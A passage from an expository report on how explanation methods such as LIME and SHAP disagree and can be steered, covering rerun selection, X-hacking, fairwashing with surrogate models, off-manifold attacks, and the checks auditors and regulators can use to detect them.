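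One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each. For 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On news articles, where the features are words, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top eleven words. On the tabular datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

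Twenty-five people, about half of them from the earlier interviews, then compared five pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might point to bias in the data. Anyone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have discarded this possible evidence of bias.

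Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of the 14 participants who met disagreements between explanations in their daily work used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no clear way to decide. The sample is too small to estimate a percentage for the profession, but none of the common reasons participants gave would stop a provider from choosing the more convenient explanation.

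### When methods should disagree

A disagreement does not have to mean that one of the methods is wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods, including all six in the COMPAS experiment, do the same kind of calculation. Each approximates the model f near an input x₀ with a linear function g, chosen to minimise an average error:

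g* = argmin over g of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, E is the average over such changes, and ℓ measures how badly g matches the model. The methods differ in the changes they make, called the *neighbourhood*, and in the error they measure. SmoothGrad adds random noise to each feature and compares slopes. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, shrinks the whole input towards zero and also compares slopes. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch off different combinations of features and compare outputs.

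For the loan formula, the choice of method changes which input ranks first, even though every method is exact. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients, 2 for income and −3 for debt, so they rank debt first. With a baseline of zero, the other four methods return 10 for income and −6 for debt, so they rank income first. Both rankings are correct, because an extra euro of debt changes her score more than an extra euro of income does, but her total income adds more to her score than her total debt subtracts.

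This explains why, in the COMPAS experiment, Vanilla Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed more.

When a model is not linear, no linear explanation can fit it everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which it fails by at least the model's distance from the nearest linear function. They also tested explanation methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They changed the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the prediction if the explanation is good. When they replaced those features with zeros, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion (which removes one feature at a time), integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead,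 SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradient did best. A provider can therefore choose a test that favours its preferred method.

Two methods that use different neighbourhoods can be expected to disagree, and the choice between them depends on which neighbourhood fits the claim. Disagreement is a warning sign when the methods should agree. SmoothGrad with very little noise should nearly match Vanilla Gradient. LIME and Kernel SHAP should match if they fill in the same values for missing features and each feature contributes to the output independently. If they fill in the same values but still differ, either the features interact, in which case a single number per feature leaves out the interaction, or the samples are too small.

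Han and colleagues recommend methods that exactly recover the model if it is linear. For continuous features, this favours the methods that return (2, −3). The rule is a sensible test of whether a method describes the model, but those numbers, like VARSHAP's values, are the same for every applicant, so they can't explain why one person was refused. It narrows the provider's choice of technique but doesn't determine which question the explanation should answer.

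Developers can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a training method that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but an auditor should ask whether the provider trained it to produce agreement between two methods before counting that agreement as independent confirmation.

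### What LIME's settings do

LIME has several settings that a provider can adjust, and it is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. **Perturb.** LIME makes many altered copies of the input. In an image it hides some segments, in a text it removes some words, and in a table it changes some values. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
2. **Weight.** Copies that resemble the original count for more. A common choice gives a copy at distance d the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ is the *kernel width*.
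3. **Fit.** LIME finds the linear formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the model's outputs. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

If the copies vary income and debt by small amounts, the loan formula gives coefficients of 2 and −3 with any kernel width, because the model is already linear. A nonlinear model behaves differently. Suppose that a lender's model scores applicants who differ only in age as follows:

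| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The bank explains the 40-year-old's score using the other four ages as altered copies. With a kernel width of 10 years, ages 30 and 50 each have a weight of 0.37, and ages 20 and 60 each have a weight of 0.02. The fitted line mostly follows the nearest ages and rises by 0.67 points per decade. With a kernel width of 30 years, the weights are 0.89 and 0.64, and the line falls by 0.48 points per decade. So the bank can tell the applicant that a higher age raises or lowers her score, depending on the kernel width, which she will never see. Both lines are the best fit for their weights, but only the first describes what would happen if she were slightly older.

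Using more copies reduces random error. Suppose two features have true coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10 with 100 copies. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, LIME will put the two features in the wrong order in about 36% of runs. With 10,000 copies, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the order is wrong in about 1 run in 5,000. A narrow kernel increases random error because it gives most copies almost no weight. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't test the fitted formula on held-out copies, so the formula may fit random noise in a small sample.

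LIME gives each segment of an image a single value, so someone also has to decide how to divide the image into segments. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) shows two visibly different LIME maps for the same classifier and the same photograph of a grain, each made with a different segmentation.

For example, suppose a pink patch on a barley grain raises a classifier's probability of disease by 0.4. If one segment fits the patch exactly, that segment gets 0.4. If the segment covers half the grain, the map marks half the grain as evidence of disease. If a boundary cuts the patch in two and either half alone is enough to produce the full increase, hiding one half matters only when the other is hidden too. With equal weights, each half gets 0.2, and the patch looks less important than it is.

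### Heat maps pixel by pixel

Methods that give every pixel its own value don't need segmentation, but they have other settings. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the output's value back through the network layer by layer, using a rule that someone must choose for each layer. Tětková and colleagues got different maps of the same grain from three sets of rules.

For a colour image, the technique also gives each pixel three attributions, one each for red, green and blue, but a heat map usually shows only one number per pixel. If a pixel's attributions are +3, −3 and 0, their mean is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. Their maximum is 3, which makes the pixel look like strong evidence for the class. Their root mean square is about 2.4, which makes the pixel look important but doesn't show whether it counts for or against the class. Tětková and colleagues argue that software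 cannot tune such settings automatically, because no single measure captures how good an explanation is. There is therefore no standard result that a provider can aim for or an auditor can require.

They also propose converting several methods' maps to a common scale and averaging them. On many of their measures, the average map did better than a method picked at random, so averaging is a reasonable precaution for somebody who has no time to compare methods. However, if the methods use different neighbourhoods, the average can mix answers to different questions, as an average over baselines can.

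When Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of an image classifier, the pixel maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, so the order of the pixels in one map was almost unrelated to their order in the other. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored the same image segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. They suggest that the size of the image units may drive how much the maps disagree. Their comparison can't establish this, because the segment maps and the pixel maps also came from different methods.

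### Running SHAP again

The third strategy is to rerun the same technique with the same settings. SHAP usually draws its background data at random, so a second run can give a different attribution. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term *explanation multiplicity* for such differences between runs of one method on the same query.

Their opening example is an applicant from the German Credit dataset whom a neural network rates as a bad risk with 94% probability. One run of SHAP put her credit amount, existing credits and loan duration at the top. Another run, with the same network and the same application, put her savings, checking account and credit history there. Over five runs, the six features behaved as follows:

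| Feature | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

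To find out how common the problem is, Hwang and colleagues varied two random seeds, changing one while keeping the other fixed. The model seed determines how training turns out, and the explainer seed determines which background rows SHAP draws. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. The researchers made five runs per person and compared all ten pairs of runs, for five types of model on four datasets.

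They compared runs by distance and by rank. The distance measure is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of attributions. The main rank measure looks only at the two sets of top-three features:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set)

The two kinds of measure can give opposite impressions. Suppose that one run gives debt 0.050, income 0.048, age 0.046 and job 0.045, and that another gives age 0.044 and job 0.047, with the others unchanged. The straight-line distance between the runs is only 0.003. But job has replaced age in the top three, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A letter telling an applicant the top three factors would show that replacement but not the small changes in the scores.

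The following results are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, whose top three changed most often. The percentages come from reruns that changed only the explainer seed.

| Dataset | People tested | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Usually the larger source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | model seed |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | model seed |
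| ACS Income | 9,192 | 24% | explainer seed |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | explainer seed |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that small datasets produce more varied models, which fits the pattern in the last column. So a provider trying to steer an explanation can gain more from retraining the model if it has little data, and more from rerunning the explainer if it has plenty.

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. For 67.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. Confident predictions were generally more stable than uncertain ones, but on this dataset they were less stable for several types of model.

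Hwang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the changes were large by some outside standard, so they built random reference levels. For ranks, they used the Mallows model, which shuffles a shared ordering and makes larger departures from it less likely. For distances, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. The typical distance between two such random divisions is

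√{ [2T² / (κ + 1)] × [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)] }

where T is the total, d the number of features, r the size of a favoured group, ρ the average share that this group receives, and κ a number that is larger when the shares vary less. Almost no pair of SHAP runs exceeded the distance reference, while many exceeded the rank reference. Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability".

The contrast is partly due to the thresholds. The total of 0.4 is the same for everyone, and for ten features the lowest distance reference is about 0.125, roughly forty times the distance in the small example above. The rank threshold is far easier to exceed. On German Credit it is 0.298, and replacing one feature in the top three gives 0.5, so any change in which features make the top three exceeds the threshold. The raw frequencies are better evidence than the gap between the two measures. On Give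 Me Some Credit, two runs named different top-three features about half the time.

The explainer seed did not control every random step. German Credit has sixteen features, which form 65,536 possible groups. Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of these, selected at random using a seed that Hwang and colleagues could not fix. On the other three datasets it could evaluate every group, so the variation there probably came from the background sample. Consistent with this, disagreement on Diabetes fell to roughly zero when they used the entire training set as background. On German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks under most sampling methods.

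With larger background samples, the top three features differed less often between pairs, but they still differed. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of differing pairs from 49% to 19%. On a medical dataset with 278 features, about four in five pairs differed with a background of 100 rows.

### A stable result can still be the wrong one

A provider could reduce this variation by using K-Means to group the training data into clusters and taking 100 representative points as the background. Hwang and colleagues found that K-Means explanations varied much less between runs than explanations that used randomly drawn rows. But the K-Means explanations often differed more from explanations that used the full training data than the random-row explanations did.

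The clearest result is for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random rows and 16% with CTE, a method that selects a sample to resemble the full data. Across model types on that dataset, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%. The comparison covers only two datasets. Some of the neural-network results came from separate runs whose outputs did not quite match, so the decision-tree figures deserve the most weight.

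The representative points from K-Means form a different background population, so the K-Means result isn't necessarily an error. But it may not support a bank's statement that it compared the applicant with its customers as a whole. An auditor who reran the bank's software would get the same three factors each time and could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

### Picking a run

Random variation becomes a means of steering when the provider can look at several results before choosing one. Suppose that debt is normally among an applicant's top three factors but drops out in 20% of independent runs. The chance that it stays in the top three through ten runs is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A bank that wants a letter without debt therefore has an 89% chance of getting at least one suitable result:

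1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a result appears with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A result that appears in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs and a 95% chance in 59.

Reruns take little time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to generate explanations for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that speed, 59 runs for one applicant would take about ten minutes. With algorithms such as DiCE, which return several counterfactuals at once, the provider doesn't need to rerun anything.

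The formula requires the probability for the particular applicant, and an average over many applicants can mislead. Suppose debt drops out in 40% of runs for half the applicants and never for the rest. The average is 20%, but ten runs would produce a suitable letter for only about half of all applicants.

An auditor needs many letters to tell whether the bank picked its runs, because an honest bank that ran SHAP once per applicant would also leave out debt 20% of the time. Across twenty such applicants, an honest bank would omit debt from about four letters, while a bank that chose from ten runs for each applicant could omit it from about eighteen. An auditor with access to the model could rerun the explanations to estimate the expected number of omissions, then compare it with the number in the bank's letters.

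## How choosing among equally accurate models changes the explanation

Even a bank that runs SHAP once, on all its data and against an agreed reference group, has already chosen which model to explain. Researchers call the set of models that perform about equally well on a task the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, define it by the condition

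L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) × L(f*)

where L measures a model's error, f* is a reference model, such as the best one found, and τ is the tolerance. If the reference model gets 10% of cases wrong and τ is 0.1, the set contains every model of the chosen type that gets at most 11% wrong.

### A postcode that stands in for ethnic origin

Suppose the bank's town has a northern and a southern district. Everyone in the south belongs to an ethnic minority, nobody in the north does, and half the applicants live in each district. Southern applicants have repaid less often, so the bank's training software finds that a penalty of 2 points for them improves its predictions. It can build the penalty in many ways:

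score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − w × south − (2 − w) × minority

Here "south" and "minority" are 1 for a southern applicant and 0 for a northern one, and w can be any number. The two penalties always add up to 2, so every version of the formula gives every applicant the same score and is equally accurate. With marginal SHAP values and all applicants as background data, a southern applicant gets these attributions:

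| w | Postcode | Ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1½ | +½ |

Each row correctly describes its own formula. With w = 2, the bank can say that its model ignores ethnic origin. With w = 3, it can say that belonging to the minority raised her score, because the formula would give a minority applicant in the north an extra point. But there are no minority applicants in the north, and southern applicants lose the same 2 points as before.

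Conditional SHAP values would be −½ and −½ in every row, because the models agree on every combination of features that occurs in the data. In a real town, postcode and ethnic origin are not perfectly correlated, so the models would disagree about some people, and the models' conditional SHAP values could differ too.

The choice of w can still matter to the applicant. If she moves north, she gains 2 points under the postcode formula and nothing under the ethnic-origin formula.

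### Searching for a convenient model

In *X-Hacking* (2025), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues gave that name to searching for a model that has acceptable accuracy and the explanation one wants. They tested how easy this is on 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, using AutoML, software that automatically tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. Their reference model was a random forest with default settings, and their target was the feature with the largest average absolute SHAP value.

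In the first experiment, an AutoML program searched for accurate models for an hour per dataset, without considering explanations. The researchers checked whether the target feature had dropped out of the top three in any model that was more accurate than the random forest. They found no such model for about a third of the datasets, but for a similar share, the feature had dropped out in almost every more accurate model.

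The second experiment used a *directed search*, which looks for models with high accuracy and a low SHAP value for a chosen feature. The researchers ran it for 12 hours on the four leading features of each dataset, 92 in all. For 20 features, they found no model at least as accurate as the random forest, and they interpret this as robustness to X-hacking. But the search may have failed on those 20 because the random forest was hard to match, in which case we would learn little about the features. Accuracy was the only criterion for an acceptable model, so the other 72 features did not necessarily become unimportant.

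For 15 of the 23 datasets, the directed search took less than an hour to find an acceptable model that ranked the random forest's top feature outside the top three. The median time for those 15 was 47 seconds, and only German Credit, at 55 minutes, took longer than six minutes. The search took 10 seconds on a blood-donation dataset. That dataset has four features, so the one that mattered most to the random forest came last in an equally good model. The researchers had up to 192 processors, but a bank could rent as many.

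A failed search is weak evidence that a feature cannot be displaced. On a dataset about heart disease, the first experiment suggested that the top feature would be hard to displace, yet the directed search displaced it in 24 seconds. The direction of a feature's effect can also change between models. On the same dataset, greater height lowered the predicted risk in some of the models that beat the random forest, but raised it or had no clear effect in the others and in the random forest itself.

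A default random forest can be a weak baseline, so some of the acceptable models may have been clearly worse than the best available one. The SHAP values also came from small samples, with 50 background rows and 100 explained cases, so a feature close to third place might have changed rank by chance. Sharma and colleagues present no case of X-hacking in practice. Their experiments measure the opportunity for it, as Goethals and colleagues' scenarios did for switching techniques.

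The AutoML package also affects the opportunity for X-hacking. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska et al., 2026) compared two packages on 28 datasets. AutoGluon produced larger and more diverse Rashomon sets, but their explanations were stable. H2O produced smaller sets whose predictions and explanations varied much more, so its users were more exposed to X-hacking. An auditor therefore can't judge the risk by counting the models a provider could choose from.

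### Why redundant features make this possible

Sharma and colleagues trace the problem to redundancy among features. In simulated data, they could reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy only when other features carried the same information.

A linear model shows the cost of moving an attribution. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the best linear model uses both. A provider who wants the first feature to look less important reduces its coefficient by δ and adjusts the second coefficient to compensate as well as possible. The average squared error then rises by

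δ² × (1 − ρ²)

If the features are exact copies, as with postcode and ethnic origin above, ρ is 1 and the change does not increase the model's error. At a correlation of 0.9, the error rises by 0.19δ². If the features are uncorrelated, the second feature cannot compensate for the change, and the error rises by the full δ².

Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy. This holds in the linear example, where accuracy means closeness to the correct number. It can fail when accuracy means the share of correct decisions, which is what their searches measured. Suppose income and debt are independent, and each is low (0) for half of all applicants and high (1) for the other half. One bank approves applicants whose score, income − debt, is at least 1. Another uses the score 10 × income − debt and approves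 those with at least 10. Both approve exactly the people with high income and low debt. For the score of a refused applicant with high income and high debt, the SHAP values are +½ for income and −½ for debt at the first bank, and +5 and −½ at the second. The second bank can therefore present her debt as a minor factor, even though it is the only reason for the refusal.

Independence also gives less protection when the auditor accepts models less accurate than the best achievable. If the best model is right 90% of the time and the auditor accepts 85%, the provider can give up 5 percentage points of accuracy to get a better-looking explanation.

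### A fairer-looking surrogate

So far the bank has explained the same model it uses. It can also keep using an unfair model and choose among simple surrogates that imitate it to explain it. Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model appear fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this with a surrogate.

In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions and the company has to explain them. The company collects the model's decisions about these people and fits *rule lists* to them, which are short sequences of if-then rules. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for a rule list that minimises

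(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rule list and the model decide differently, and 1 minus this share is the rule list's *fidelity*. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. K is the number of rules, while β and λ set how much unfairness and the number of rules count. After finding the best list, the algorithm removes one of that list's conditions from the available set and searches again, which produces a series of alternatives. The researchers generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings. They picked the one with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the model's unfairness.

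On Adult Income, the original random forest had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen surrogate had a gap of 0.058 and matched the random forest in 90.8% of cases. An auditing tool that ranks features by importance put gender second in the original model and last in the surrogate. On the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the surrogate matched the original model in only 74.8% of cases, so an auditor might well reject it.

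Explaining a single refusal is easier, because the surrogate only has to match the model's decision for that person. Aïvodji and colleagues tested refused women in the Adult Income dataset and, for each one, found a rule list that also refused her but showed no gender gap among similar people.

High fidelity is a weak safeguard because a surrogate can hide a gap between groups with few errors. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women, but otherwise matches the model, shows 250 approvals in each group. This removes the gap, yet fidelity is still 90%. With two groups of equal size, a surrogate can hide a gap of Δ by disagreeing with the model in only Δ/2 of all cases, if its rules are flexible enough to change only the necessary decisions.

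Searching for a fair surrogate is also a legitimate way to build a fair model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that several fairwashing strategies closely resemble standard methods for reducing bias. The bank misleads people only if it shows them the fairer model but keeps using the original to make decisions. If it presents a surrogate that is much fairer than its model and nearly always agrees with it, a regulator can ask why the bank doesn't use the surrogate to decide on loans.

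### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the complaining group, which offered some hope of detection. Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether this difference could be used for detection in 2021 on four datasets. Logistic-regression surrogates with less than half the original unfairness still had fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a bank-marketing dataset, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. Results were similar for people the surrogate's makers had not seen. Some surrogates also closely matched other types of model. On Adult Income, one had 95% fidelity to a neural network and 93% to 95% to three other types of model. So an auditor who tests the surrogate on a second group, or after a model update, will miss most cases.

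The researchers suggest calculating the lowest unfairness that any surrogate can show at a given level of fidelity. The range of possible unfairness values was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, so a provider has more room for fairwashing there. This calculation measures the opportunity for fairwashing but does not show whether a particular provider used it.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), look instead at where the surrogate's errors fall. They prove that even an honest surrogate usually understates the gap. If its error rates are the same in both groups, then

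surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

where T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that it approves. An honest surrogate with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 shrinks the gap of 20 points to 16. It has the same 90% fidelity as the fairwashed surrogate in the example, but its errors follow a different pattern:

| | Honest: men | Honest: women | Fairwashed: men | Fairwashed: women |
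|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's approvals that the surrogate repeats (T) | 90% | 90% | 83% | 100% |
| Model's refusals that the surrogate approves (F) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Surrogate's approval rate | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

The detector FRAUD-Detect summarises the difference between the two groups' error rates in one number, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and flags the surrogate if the number exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the complainants' data, their group membership, the decisions they received and the ability to query the surrogate, but not access to the bank's model. In one COMPAS test, halving the surrogate's gap made the divergence four times as large.

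A provider who knows about the detector can still hide some unfairness, and the threshold determines how much. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection had a gap of 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust, but that surrogate still hides half of the model's unfairness, enough to count as successful fairwashing in the 2019 study. A lower threshold would catch more of these surrogates, but it would also flag more honest ones, because a short list of rules may fit one group better than the other.

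Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The two-district town supports their argument when an auditor has only past applicants and their scores, because those records cannot show whether the bank's model uses the postcode formula or the ethnic-origin formula. An auditor who can query the model could tell which formula it uses by submitting an invented minority applicant from the north. Evidence too weak to certify a model as fair can still expose a misleading surrogate, as the uneven error rates do.

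### Checking for a hand-picked model

If the bank uses the model it explains, there is no mismatch for FRAUD-Detect to find. Sharma and colleagues suggest other checks.

One way to check a reported explanation is to build many plausible models from the same data, calculate the explanation for each, and see where the reported value falls in the distribution. If debt ranks among the three most important factors in 98% of accurate models and a bank reports one of the other 2%, an auditor has good reason to ask how the bank arrived at it. This check requires the raw data, considerable computing power and a reasonable list of models to try. The auditor chooses that list, so the bank can object that it is unrepresentative.

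This check fails when convenient explanations are common. If 30% of accurate models leave debt out of the top three, a bank that trained one model has a 30% chance of getting such a model, and a bank that picked from ten independently trained models has a 97% chance. The reported value looks ordinary in both cases. An auditor can compare many applicants' letters when a bank picks among reruns of SHAP on a fixed model. Here all the letters depend on one choice of model, so reading more of them adds little evidence about how the bank chose it.

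Another check compares the provider's code with its written report and with normal practice in the field. Software can represent each analysis as a diagram of steps and count the changes needed to turn one diagram into another. This requires access to the code, and extracting the steps from it reliably is difficult. The check can expose undisclosed or strange steps, but every step in an X-hacked analysis may be easy to defend. The code for the final model may also omit the models that the provider tried and dropped. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise argues that selection among counterfactuals can go unnoticed even if the provider shares its code and others can reproduce its results.

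The provider can also register its analysis plan before it sees any explanations. For the bank, a useful plan would specify:

- the data, and how the bank will divide it for training and testing;
- the types of model and settings it will try, and for how long;
- the rule for choosing the final model, such as the highest accuracy on test data, with ties settled by a random draw that the auditor controls;
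- the explanation technique, its settings, the reference group and the results that the bank will report.

Sharma and colleagues think such plans could be valuable if they cover the whole range of models that an AutoML program can produce. If the bank commits only to using "the best-performing model", it can redefine "best" later. Somebody also has to check that the bank did not run the analysis before registering the plan, which is hard when the bank has held the data for years. The plan has to cover later retraining as well, or the bank can pick the model it prefers at the next update.

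Registration prevents the bank from selecting an explanation, but it doesn't make any one of several equally accurate models the right one to explain. In the two-district town, an honest random draw could still select the formula with w = 3, which would lead the bank to report that minority membership raised the applicant's score. The bank's account would be fuller if it also reported how much the attribution varies across the accurate models it tried.

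### Where the comparison with p-hacking breaks down

Sharma and colleagues describe X-hacking as a form of *p-hacking*, the practice of trying many statistical analyses and reporting only those that give a significant result. In both, researchers leave out the attempts that gave unwelcome results. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an analyst may stop searching once a result looks sensible.

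Statisticians can calculate how much p-hacking distorts a result. If there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false positive 5% of the time, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of giving at least one. A researcher who admits to running 20 tests can correct for this by using a stricter level for each. SHAP rankings have no established error rate of this kind, so even if a provider admits to training 20 models, there is no agreed correction.

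New data also helps less against X-hacking than against p-hacking. A p-hacked finding is often a coincidence in one sample and tends to disappear when somebody repeats the study. But an X-hacked explanation can survive repeated testing, because the chosen model does rely on postcode and will do so for new applicants too. Larger samples help to separate features that are only partly correlated, but if two features always match, more records of the same kind won't reveal which one matters.

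Whether the explanation misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. If a medical researcher picks the model in which greater height lowers the predicted risk of heart disease, her SHAP plot describes that model correctly but is poor evidence about heart disease itself. If a bank picks the postcode formula and uses it, the explanation correctly describes the model that makes the bank's decisions. It misleads only when the bank offers it as evidence for a broader claim, such as that minority applicants are at no disadvantage.

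## What an auditor can miss when the audited party controls the model

An auditor who distrusts a bank's letters can run LIME or SHAP on the bank's model herself, choosing the technique, settings and reference group. The bank then can't skew the background sample or show her a fairer-looking surrogate, but it still built the model she queries.

### Queries about applicants who don't exist

LIME and SHAP appeal to auditors because they only require sending inputs to a model and reading its decisions. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) assumes that a company under audit allows no other access. But many of the altered inputs these methods send are unlike any real applicant, such as one describing a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. The model must still return a decision for each of these inputs, and that decision affects the explanation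 without affecting any real applicant.

In the two-district town, for example, the bank's possible formulas give different results only for people who don't exist there, so the model's output for an invented person doesn't show how it treated anyone in the bank's records.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a general reason for this. Training fits a model to real data, which usually vary in far fewer ways than the input format allows. A small greyscale image of clothing has 784 pixels, but about 30 directions of change were enough to describe the images near any given one. Training leaves largely undetermined how steeply the model's output changes in the other 750 or so directions, and many explanation methods depend heavily on this. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and almost any desired explanation, there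 is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all real data and produces that explanation.

Researchers have built models whose explanations hid a sensitive feature that determined the decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) replicated this work in ten experiments, five with SHAP and five with LIME. Each model decided real cases by a single sensitive feature, race or gender, so a correct explanation would always rank that feature first. The explanations ranked it first in 0% to 4% of cases in nine experiments, and in 35% of cases in the tenth, which used SHAP.

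### Explaining recorded decisions instead

Rawal and colleagues' own method, also called Rule of Thumb, sends the model no altered inputs. It takes decisions the model has already made and asks how much each feature value helps to predict them. It fits one formula to the whole dataset:

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) )

C(x) is the model's output, and G is the best guess when nothing is known about the person. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is the adjustment for the value of feature j, and the method reports it as that feature's importance. F turns the total into a probability if the output is a yes-or-no decision. During fitting, the method hides a random selection of features each time and adds up the adjustments for the rest, so the formula has to give a reasonable guess from any subset.

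In the same ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in 89.5% to 100% of cases. It was also faster than SHAP in one experiment with data on criminal defendants, where it explained 618 cases in about 0.6 seconds and SHAP took about 70 seconds.

In the two-district town, a southern applicant loses 2 points and the average applicant loses 1, so she is 1 point below average. If the linear version of the method hides each feature half the time, it gives −⅔ to postcode and −⅔ to ethnic origin. Together these take off more than 1 point because each feature is used to estimate the other when the other is hidden. The result correctly shows that ethnic origin predicts the score, but it is the same whichever formula the bank uses, so it can't show whether the model uses ethnic origin.

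Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb on three datasets, using models made of simple rules and one type of misleading model, which was designed to defeat LIME and SHAP. Nobody tried an attack designed to defeat Rule of Thumb itself, so the experiments don't support their claim, made at one point, that the method is invulnerable to adversarial attacks. A bank that chooses which decisions to hand over could still influence the result, so the auditor should select the records herself.

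### Keeping queries realistic

Other defences keep the usual explanation methods but restrict the queries. RelShap, which excludes combinations that break a database's rules, is one example, although its makers designed it for accuracy and not for audits. Carmichael and Scheirer review three methods that reduce the problem of misleading models:

- Neighborhood SHAP draws its reference inputs from people similar to the applicant. It is unclear how good its explanations are compared with those of ordinary SHAP.
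- CLIME, a version of LIME, obeys constraints on which inputs are allowed. Experts have to write the constraints by hand, and the data must be discrete.
- EMaP chooses its alterations so that the altered inputs keep more of the shape of the real data.

Anders and colleagues correct the explanation after it is computed, by estimating the directions in which real data vary near the input and removing the part of the explanation that points in any other direction. In the town, the model's slopes are −w for the southern district and −(2 − w) for minority membership. Among real applicants the two features always change together, so the correction replaces both slopes with their average, −1. The explanation is then the same whichever w the bank chooses.

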